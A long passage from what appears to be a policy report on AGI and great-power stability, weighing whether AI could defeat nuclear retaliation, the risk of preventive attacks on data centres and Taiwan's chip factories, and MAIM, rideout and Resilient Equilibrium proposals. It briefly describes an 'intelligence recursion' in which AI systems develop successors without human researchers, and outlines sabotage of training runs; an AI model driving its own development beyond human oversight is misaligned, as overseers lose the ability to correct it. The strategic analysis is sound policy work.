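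Fearon supports the point with Arrow's theorem, a result in economics that no method of combining individual preferences into a group choice can meet a short list of modest conditions. The theorem does not help him much, because armies have sometimes adopted new weapons quickly without ever having an ideal voting rule. His practical point about delay is stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that reaches a similar conclusion from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, and they add that slow progress in robotics may hold back the mass production of weapons.

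Robots might eventually remove much of the delay. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* describes an AI that could match 10 trillion unusually able people, each running at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies to use. The owner of such a system would have few of the staffing problems that Fearon describes. But the leader would first have to build the robots, and its rivals could prepare in the meantime.

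### Whether nuclear retaliation survives

Most of the disagreement is about nuclear weapons. To escape retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy or disable a rival's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might pinpoint every mobile launcher, run a missile defence that eliminates the rival's ability to strike back, or make the oceans "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent systems to find an adversary's weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

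Fearon calls this kind of debate "AGI Calvinball", after the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. In his example, one player supposes that AGI quickly perfects missile defence. Fearon replies that nuclear weapons don't have to travel by missile. If smugglers can bring huge quantities of drugs into a country, a government could smuggle in small nuclear devices and leave them near cities. The player then supposes that AGI detects every smuggling attempt, and Fearon answers, "That would really be something". He describes a similar exchange about attacks on NC3.

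The joke's serious point is that if a debater may assume AGI has any capability the laws of physics permit, no defence is worth planning. Racing to build AGI would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. Fearon prefers to start with what AGI could not do or would struggle to do.

An AGI cannot predict a random choice. If a general picks between several plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, an enemy's AGI can only guess which plan was chosen until the order goes out. Commanders can use the same method to decide where to send missile launchers.

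A disarming strike is also a one-off operation that nobody can rehearse in full. The attacker has to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. If the operation involves 5,000 independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99.99% chance of success, the operation has a 61% chance of succeeding. Planners could improve the odds by assigning several weapons to each target. But Fearon argues that they could not know the odds, because they could not run a real test to learn whether each step's chance of success was 99.99% or 99%. Simulations would rest on assumptions that nobody could check.

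He somewhat overstates this difficulty. A navy can test whether new sensors detect its own submarines, and it can follow a rival's submarines for months in peacetime. If it tracked all of them continuously for a year, its leaders would have good reason to be confident in that part of the plan. They would still not know how the parts would work together when the plan was carried out, or what the rival had kept hidden for use in a war.

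Decoys make the attacker's problem harder still. Fearon draws here on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining information from many sensors may be beyond any computer, even a quantum computer. For example, if three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports to one another. With 20 objects each, the number has 37 digits. Computers can often find a good match without trying every possibility, so these numbers do not make tracking hopeless. But a good match may not be enough if the attacker must not miss even a few launchers.

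Fearon also points to *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025) by Geist and Alvin Moon, which discusses the limits that physics and computational complexity place on AGI. The commenter on the LessWrong essay thinks it unhelpful to conflate what no AI could do with how far AI could surpass people. This is a fair warning, because a system can be far from omniscient and still far more capable than any human staff. The limits that Geist and Moon discuss would protect a nuclear force only where they constrain the attacker's task.

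Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a perfect first strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile defence could stop, apparently partly because it worries about American defences. States could also hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. If AGI did make it possible to track submarines throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

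Goldstein and Salib are less sure than Fearon. They note that nuclear weapons are old technology that no outsider can hack directly, and that churning seawater limits how far usable information such as engine noise can travel, whatever the sensor. But they still think Aschenbrenner could be right. They write that the most common mistake people make when discussing AI is to underrate its potential, and the second most common is to assume that it can do anything. Even Fearon makes one exception, saying he does not know what could be done if AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders or officers. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems then.

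Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) challenge Fearon more directly in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Fearon had asked how anyone could usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of, and they take him to be discounting the threat for that reason. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They add that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

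They are right about the logic, but their reply concerns the threat from superintelligence in general and does not rebut most of Fearon's chapter. His particular reasons for thinking that retaliation would survive, such as decoys and untestable plans, do not depend on whether anyone can define superintelligence. The gorilla comparison is a reason to be less confident in any answer, but it does not make a successful disarming strike likely.

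Whether AGI gives one state a decisive advantage may depend more on timing than on physical limits. A threatened state could adopt most of Fearon's countermeasures, but several of them take years. If AGI gave its owner a working method of tracking submarines within a year, and the rival needed five years to build and hide other weapons, the rival would be exposed for four years. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a successful first strike against today's forces, and that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organization. He guesses that few leaders would gamble on a planned attack even then.

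States' responses to the threat of a decisive advantage could be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect governments that feared losing their nuclear arsenals to take measures they would now reject. They might give more officers the authority to launch, in case AI-guided drones killed the president, or install "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. A weak state might threaten to blow up a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which missile defences could not prevent. These measures would all raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion, even if no state came close to a decisive advantage.

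### Catching up and stealing

Unless a rival has enough secure missiles, it needs to match the leader's AI, and theft would be the quickest way to catch up. A thief would most need the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, on which a company at the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. They judged that companies were very unlikely to reach level four or five through quick fixes over a few months.

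Rendall and colleagues also report the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. But if the leader were improving quickly, a stolen model would soon be outdated, and a rival would have to keep stealing. It would also need the chips and skill to use what it stole. The leader's own AI might also strengthen its security until theft became impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this possibility as one reason why none of their doubts about a lasting lead is conclusive. A rival that could neither steal nor catch up might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

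The premise that one state could defeat another's nuclear retaliation is the least plausible of the five, at least when the other state has varied and well-hidden forces. It is more plausible when that state has a small arsenal or responds slowly.

### Dominance below the nuclear threshold

AGI could help a state a great deal without giving it a decisive advantage. Fearon expects AGI to improve the targeting of conventional weapons, which might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders once several states had it, because an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory. Cyber operations might discourage war if both sides were good at them, since neither could be sure that its own systems would work. But a state that could cripple its enemy's military networks while protecting its own might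 gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

Nuclear weapons would limit what the leading state could do with such an advantage. American nuclear forces did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, because the threat to use them in Ukraine's defence was not credible. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect a state with superior AI to win proxy wars and perhaps to start more of them. They think that if the United States lost the race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

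Some disputes lie between these cases. Fearon compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state with much better conventional weapons can still lose the auction if its opponent cares more about the outcome. Fearon gives Taiwan as one example of an issue both sides might care about intensely. If AGI gave one side the advantage in a war there, the other would have to accept defeat or raise the risk of nuclear war.

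## Whether fear of a rival's AI could lead to a preventive attack

A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it at a disadvantage could try to stop the rival's programme before that happens. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers such a preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. The attacker could be the state that is falling behind, or a state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one with it.

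### What corresponds to a nuclear first strike

According to Mueller, an attack on an AI programme could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them, using missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination. If hackers corrupted a training run and the model turned out worse than expected, its developers might blame their own code, whereas they would recognise a missile strike as an attack. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest new data centres to become high-value targets.

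These attacks differ from a nuclear first strike because they leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact. China could destroy every large data centre in the United States and still face American missile submarines. First-strike stability in the strict sense would therefore hold, and the attack would be more like bombing a country's reactors to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

The chips, staff and copies of models that remain after an attack are the equivalent of a surviving missile force. Suppose a country trains a model in 20 equal data centres and loses 15 of them. A training run that would have taken six months now takes two years, if the work can be moved to the remaining five. An attack after training may achieve much less, because developers can copy a finished model onto drives and hide them. The surviving chips and models make the attack less useful, but they don't give the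 country a way to retaliate, as surviving missiles would.

Invulnerable Soviet missiles reassured McNamara, but an invulnerable AI programme would not reassure a rival who fears what the programme will produce. Once the programme is fully protected, the rival can no longer attack it, so the rival may attack before then. Supporters of MAIM want AI facilities to stay vulnerable partly for this reason.

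The pressure to strike first that Schelling described is weak between AI programmes today, because destroying a rival's data centres would not stop it from attacking with missiles and hackers. The pressure would grow if AI systems ran the attacks, since the side that first disabled the other's data centres would also disarm it.

A nuclear power that detects missiles in flight may have minutes to respond. A government worried about a rival's AI instead follows the rival's progress over months or years, so it has time to think but no clear signal to wait for.

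### Why the case for racing is also a case for attack

Katzke and Futerman address people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. The case for racing depends on two assumptions: that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments are rational. Katzke and Futerman accept both without trying to prove them, and ask what else follows.

One assumption is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. For that, it must increase military power very suddenly, since rivals could match gradual gains, and it must be able to undermine nuclear retaliation. The other assumption is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If both assumptions are true, a nuclear-armed rival will see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence.

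The rival must also act before the project succeeds, because a decisive advantage would leave it unable to deter the United States. Katzke and Futerman think the rival might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. It could not be sure of avoiding nuclear retaliation, but it might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. They also cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the states that were behind regularly went to war.

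They argue that the United States could race without a significant risk of war only if its rivals had not noticed what superintelligence could do, if it could hide its progress, or if China thought its own chance of winning was good enough. Rivals who had not noticed would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race against them. Hiding the project is unlikely to work because its energy use, construction and supply chains would give it away. And a race close enough to keep China hopeful would leave no spare time for safety.

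If rivals can steal the research through espionage, they keep up and the race achieves little. But if strict security prevents this, force may be the only way left to stop the project. Such security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

This is a good argument against anyone who says the United States must race because losing would be fatal, since China would have the same reason to fear losing. But it shows only that rivals would have a reason to attack, which other reasons could outweigh. A government could accept every assumption and still hold back because it did not know where enough of the data centres were, or because it expected nuclear retaliation from the United States, which would still have its whole arsenal at that point.

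A rival might also not believe that reaching AGI first is decisive. Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans reach it first, steal or copy what it needed, and try to use the technology better. Attacking American laboratories would then interfere with that plan.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their example, both get 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is greater than one in nine. The threshold is low because they think winning would be nearly as bad as losing. If racing alone were worth 9 points, the chance would have to be better than even for holding back to make sense.

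### When an attack would look worthwhile

A simple calculation shows what else a government would have to believe before attacking. The rule and the numbers are this report's illustration and are not taken from the works discussed. A state attacks if p × q × L is greater than C, where p is the chance its leaders see of the rival gaining dominance, q is the chance that an attack would prevent this, L is the loss they would suffer under a dominant rival, and C is the loss they would suffer from attacking, including from any war that follows.

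| Situation | p | q | L | C | p × q × L | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful leaders consider war | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 15 | No |
| Alarmed leaders with good targets consider war | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 54 | Yes |
| Leaders are certain of the danger but have poor targets | 1.0 | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 30 | No |
| Doubtful leaders consider secret sabotage | 0.5 | 0.15 | 100 | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |
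| The same sabotage has a 10% chance of causing war | 0.5 | 0.15 | 100 | 9 | 7.5 | No |

In this example, even leaders who are certain that the rival will dominate them do not start a war when an attack has only a 30% chance of working. Sabotage is much easier to justify because its cost is low, and the main deterrent is the chance that it will escalate. In the last row, that chance adds 4 to the cost of 5.

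Talks could change some of these terms more easily than others. Talks could lower p if governments gave each other notice of large training runs or agreed on limits they could check. But they could also raise p if a government learned from them that its rival was further ahead than it had thought.

Talks could reduce L if the leading state promised to respect its rivals' independence, but a state with overwhelming power could break that promise. Mueller thinks positive incentives work best when the benefits continue and depend on good behaviour. A rival might therefore trust a continuing share in the technology more than a promise.

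Each side could raise C by saying which attacks it would answer with force. Mueller warns that a precise red line may encourage an opponent to carry out attacks that fall just short of it. Threats also do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. He also notes that a state losing the race might happily accept retaliation in kind, since its own AI industry would be weaker than the one it attacked.

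States can reduce the chance that a preventive attack would succeed without holding talks, by dispersing and protecting their data centres. Talks might even increase that chance, because inspectors who locate chips to verify a limit would also be gathering targeting information. An agreement that reduced fear but exposed more targets could leave the risk of attack about the same.

This simplified calculation treats an attack as either a success or a failure, though many attacks would only delay the rival. It also assumes that the alternative to attacking is peace. Leaders who saw an 80% chance of fighting the same war later would count only 8 of the 40 as an extra loss from fighting now, and the doubtful leaders in the first row would then attack.

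### Beliefs about AI and the missing threshold

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress or effects of AGI. Fearon may be right that AGI could not defeat nuclear retaliation, but a government that believed otherwise might still launch a preventive attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first state to get it would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Such exercises are weak evidence of how often real governments would attack, but they suggest that a belief in first-mover advantage can also lead officials to spend less time checking whether the belief is true.

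The United States could be the attacker as well as the target. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. The two recommendations are compatible, but Chinese officials who read both might reasonably want to start the talks with the possibility of US intervention.

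Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has limited influence over how AGI is described, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make large claims. A rival's intelligence service may therefore hear predictions that AGI will transform world power from people who are partly trying to raise money.

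An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that governments may also be unable to tell when a rival has reached superintelligence. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials refused to believe this evidence until they saw more intelligence. A similar way to detect superintelligence is unlikely to exist, and even its developers may take time to recognize what they have.

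A government planning a preventive attack would struggle to decide when to strike. The danger might never have materialized if it attacked early, but by the time it had proof, the rival might already have copied the finished model or begun to use it. Without a clear signal, a company's boast or one surprising test result might convince the government that this was its last chance to act.

Uncertainty can also make leaders more cautious. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that doubt about the nuclear balance could encourage arms racing but weaken the incentive to strike first, since an attacker would know less about what it faced. The same is probably true of AI, because leaders who cannot tell whether a rival is one year or ten years from a decisive system have only a weak reason to start a war now. Delaney notes that a sudden advance might catch China unawares, though this would be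 surprising after years of fairly steady progress. If that happened, Beijing would not launch a preventive attack, because it would not know about the threat.

Sarah Kreps, who contributed to the same volume as Mueller, thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main source of danger, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Transparency would help with the lack of a threshold. Speed would help only with transparency, because a fast, secret race would give governments less time to correct a mistaken fear.

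### Why war remains unlikely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which pressure to prevent a rival's rise might lead to war. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but higher when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

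The state with the advantage is the more dangerous one, even though the follower has more to fear. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while its rival has to guess. The leader might also use AGI to make an attack more effective (a higher q in the calculation) and to protect itself from retaliation (a lower C). The follower has fewer means of acting on its fear.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes four factors that the later version treats as decisive: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever comes first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state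 that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

Those dangerous conditions are close to the ones Katzke and Futerman assume, so the two works disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Katzke and Futerman describe what would happen if leaders believed in a sudden and decisive advantage, while Burdette and Demelash also ask whether leaders would think an attack would probably succeed with acceptable consequences. A preventive attack may be unlikely today, but it could become more likely if governments came to share the expectations of the most optimistic AI developers. Even a small chance of war between nuclear powers justifies some effort to reduce it.

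### American thinking about China's bomb

The United States faced a similar choice over China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records. President Kennedy regarded a nuclear-armed China as a grave danger, and in 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options ranging from sabotage to air strikes. That July, the American envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Nikita Khrushchev in Moscow about stopping the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

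Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a Chinese nuclear bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack that would do great political damage or carry great military risk. He also doubted that an attack would do more than delay China's program. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked strike but wanted to reconsider if war with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

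In the calculation, L turned out to be smaller than Kennedy had feared, q was doubtful and C was high. The case supports Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive attacks are hard to justify, even for a much stronger state. It also shows the value of assessing what a rival could do with a new capability. American leaders became less alarmed partly because their analysts told them that the United States could still deter China if China had a few bombs.

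The comparison has limits. In 1964 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and could tolerate being wrong about a country that had none. A government that expected a rival's AI to disarm it would not have that margin for error. States have also attacked when the target could not hit back very hard, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

Harriman's visit to Moscow suggests that talks do not always reduce the danger of attack. While there to negotiate a limited ban on nuclear tests, he also explored joint action against a third country. If Washington and Beijing discussed AI, other states might worry that the two were agreeing on which countries' AI programs to stop.

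### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan is the most likely place for fears about AI to become part of a nuclear crisis. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips there, including Nvidia's AI chips. Katzke and Futerman name chip factories among the likely targets of a preventive attack. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, and the United States might fight to defend it.

China has had reasons to fight over Taiwan since long before anyone worried about AGI. Mueller points out that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions, even if AI played no part in causing the war. President Johnson's advisers reasoned similarly in 1964, since many of the added drawbacks of attacking a rival's most worrying programme disappear once a war has begun.

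AI may give Beijing another motive to act against Taiwan. If Chinese leaders thought that American companies were a few years from a decisive system and needed several more generations of Taiwanese chips to build it, they would see stopping chip production as a way to slow those companies down. But existing data centres would keep running, so an attack on the factories would do little to stop a system that was nearly finished. It would also hurt China's own electronics industry, which buys chips from Taiwan.

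A misunderstanding may be more likely than a deliberate attack on AI. A Chinese blockade meant to pressure Taiwan's government would also stop AI chip exports. Washington might conclude that Beijing was trying to cripple American AI and respond more forcefully than it otherwise would. In a crisis, Beijing might in turn see an American effort to evacuate engineers and equipment from Taiwan's chip factories as preparation for war.

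TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, and more production outside Taiwan would make the island a less useful target. But new factories take years to build. During that time, a Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan's chips would know that doing so would be less effective each year. Similar expectations have made preventive war tempting in the past.

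## Three proposals for stabilizing the competition: sabotage threats, hardening and restraint

Strategists have proposed three ways for governments that fear a rival's AI to avoid a war over it. Governments could threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance, build an AI industry that can survive an attack, or promise not to attack while preparing society for AI's effects. Each proposal is based on a different lesson from nuclear strategy.

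### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as part of a larger strategy that also aims to prevent the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips and keep others from reaching superintelligence first. Under MAIM, each power watches the other's AI projects. If one makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance, the other disables the project before it can succeed. Each government expects its own bid to fail this way, so neither makes one.

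A government carrying out this sabotage might first quietly hack a data centre to degrade a training run, and bomb the building only if milder measures failed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names one activity that would clearly justify disruption, an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human researchers. The AI-assisted research that companies do today would not count.

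MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they are vulnerable now. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid any hardening that could look like a drastic escalation.

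MAIM is both a forecast and a proposal. The forecast, on which Delaney concentrates, is that great powers will use force to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. The proposal is to make this sabotage more orderly and predictable. In talks, governments would tell each other which activities they would disrupt and how far they would go. The simplest version needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope that data centre inspections and checks on the location of chips will eventually supplement spying and sabotage. Such checks would also reveal targets, which is part of their purpose under MAIM.

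### How far MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side refrains from launching a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line that nobody could mistake, whereas outsiders may not notice when an AI system takes over its own development. They also stress that the victim of a nuclear attack could very probably retaliate.

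Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics are judging MAIM as a threat of retaliation, and compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. On this view, it does not matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur, because the project fails either way.

The reply is fair, but if it is right, MAIM lacks much of what makes MAD reassuring. A state that starts a nuclear war risks its cities, while a state that bids for AI dominance under MAIM risks mainly the project. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) therefore doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that suffers it. If success is worth 100 points to a government, stopping is worth nothing and a failed bid loses 5, the government should go ahead even with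 a 5% chance of success. If a failed bid lost 100, it would need better than an even chance.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best response is that threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push a rival towards safer ones. A government that complies gives up only the recursion and keeps the rest of its AI industry, while one that defies the threat could lose both. It therefore has less to lose by complying, at least if it believes that the safer methods will not leave it far behind.

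The proposal for sabotage threats is less convincing about attribution. It calls for early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project, but a rival that does not know who attacked, or that mistakes the attack for a bug in its own code, will not get the warning.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarizes the rest of the RAND critique. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also block the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry. Rehman and his co-authors fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The point about hundreds of targets applies to an attempt to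 destroy a whole AI industry. But spoiling one training run might take access to only one data centre, though the developer could start again.

MAIM assumes that outsiders can detect some level of AI progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper by David Abecassis, begins with a 2023 article whose plan relies on the same assumption. In that article, MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by air strike. Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They add that inspections could support an earlier red line if a recursion were faster.

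Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But a ruined power grid would be obvious to everyone, leaving doubt only about Washington's response, whereas states may not know whether a suspected recursion has happened at all. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but MAIM adds open preparation for attacks and asks states to leave their data centres exposed to them.

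The red line might also apply to the United States first. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote the heads of two American ones, Anthropic and OpenAI. MIRI describes MAIM as including limits on a state's own AI development as well as threats against its rivals. China would have little reason to accept limits that didn't also bind the United States, so Washington would probably have to restrain its own companies.

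### AGI Rideout

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the American AI industry should have similar resilience. They worry about an all-out race in which states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

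Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. They also propose that it develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear, so that coming second would not leave it defenceless. A government confident of surviving second place would have less reason to race recklessly or attack the leader. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

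*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post, describes the details second-hand, so its account calls for some caution. It lists dispersed and duplicated facilities, protection for key staff, an agency to develop countermeasures, and an intelligence centre to watch for dangerous military uses of AI. Watching for military uses may be easier than spotting when a rival reaches AGI. For example, a navy that has learned to track submarines from the air still has to build and test the sensors, and other countries may notice, though a new cyberweapon leaves far fewer traces.

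Rideout works only if the United States develops each countermeasure before its rival can exploit the corresponding weapon. It also depends on how the rival interprets the hardening. The blog post suggests that Beijing might see hardening as preparation for a bid for technological monopoly, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a heavily hardened race would invite panic. Chinese leaders would have less to fear if they trusted their own countermeasures, so rideout would be more stabilizing if both countries adopted it.

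According to the blog post, the strategy would probably also be expensive, since dispersal and duplication take money and engineers away from faster progress. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to adopt it anyway. He describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that view, a country benefits from resilience even if no rival attacks it.

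Rideout does not require rivals to agree. American officials could still use talks to explain why they were protecting data centres and to hear whether Beijing believed them.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities so that others did not expect it to subjugate them. Its intelligence agencies would follow Chinese progress closely and learn to trace AI-enabled attacks to their source. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

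Like Frelinger and Mueller, Mazarr would disperse and defend the AI industry, but his main proposal is resilience across the whole of society. This would include much stronger cybersecurity, better protection for critical infrastructure, public training, disaster recovery plans and work on keeping AI systems under control. He expects the more pressing dangers to be a series of separate attacks and accidents, few of them caused deliberately by another great power. Bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent, for example, a terrorist attack with a new pathogen.

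Mazarr admits that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little to depend on the promises alone. Each government would rely mainly on knowing roughly where the other stood, staying close behind or ahead, and being able to withstand a shock.

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, because the other could retaliate with its surviving weapons. MAIM would instead depend on readiness to strike first. Mazarr concedes that both superpowers toyed with weapons suited to a first strike, but he says their senior leaders always recognized that large-scale nuclear strikes were futile.

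He is right about nuclear stability, but this does not settle how states should treat data centres. Cold War theorists wanted missiles to be safe and cities to be exposed. A frontier data centre resembles both, because it does valuable civilian work, as a city does, and might also produce a decisive weapon. Its resemblance to a city is a reason to leave it exposed, as MAIM requires, while its resemblance to a missile is a reason to protect it. Neither comparison fits very well, because a data centre that survives an attack does not retaliate by itself. Mazarr wants the United States to be able to retaliate with "a wide range of tools", which in practice would include the armed forces it already has.

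Staying level could also be difficult, because each government would have to judge the other's progress from incomplete intelligence. A cautious government would aim to be somewhat ahead in case it had underestimated the other, and if both did this, they would be racing.

Of the three designs, Resilient Equilibrium would require the most negotiation. Negotiators would have to draft the pledges, agree on what each side would disclose, and coordinate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They would also have to decide what counts as an attack. A promise not to bomb data centres is fairly clear, but one that also covered hacking would be hard to enforce against intelligence services that routinely break into foreign computers.

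### An uncertain report of self-improvement

Suppose an American agency intercepts a message claiming that a Chinese laboratory's AI now does all the research on its successor and is improving rapidly. Before the message arrived, analysts thought there was a 5% chance that this was true. They would expect such a message 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% if it were false, because people exaggerate and agencies misinterpret what they intercept. The chance that the claim is true is now about 30%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to about 77%, but might take a month to arrive.

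Under MAIM, a government that began sabotage after the first report would be attacking an innocent project seven times in ten. The escalation ladder limits the harm, since leaders could start by demanding an explanation or causing a minor disruption. But a minor disruption might not stop a real recursion, and if China discovered the sabotage, it would have good reason to hide and harden its next project. Leaders could wait for the second report if the recursion would take a year, but not if it would take three weeks. Inspections already in place would help more than any threat, so MAIM would work best here in its most cooperative form.

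Under rideout, leaders could respond without deciding whether the report was true. They could check the security of submarines and command systems, speed up work on countermeasures and make sure important AI facilities had backups. They would have wasted some money if the report was false, and would be relying on their countermeasures and nuclear forces to hold if it was true. The blog post objects that if a system improved fast enough, every countermeasure could come too late. Fearon's reasons for doubting that AI could disarm a varied and well-hidden nuclear force partly answer this objection.

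Under Resilient Equilibrium, Washington would keep its promise not to attack and ask Beijing for an explanation. Beijing would probably deny the report whether or not it was true, so the answer would help only if it came with evidence. Meanwhile, the aim of keeping level with China would push American companies to automate more of their own research. Chinese intelligence would notice, and a false alarm could start the race that both governments wanted to avoid.

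Officials reading the same report might disagree about how urgent it was. In exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI.
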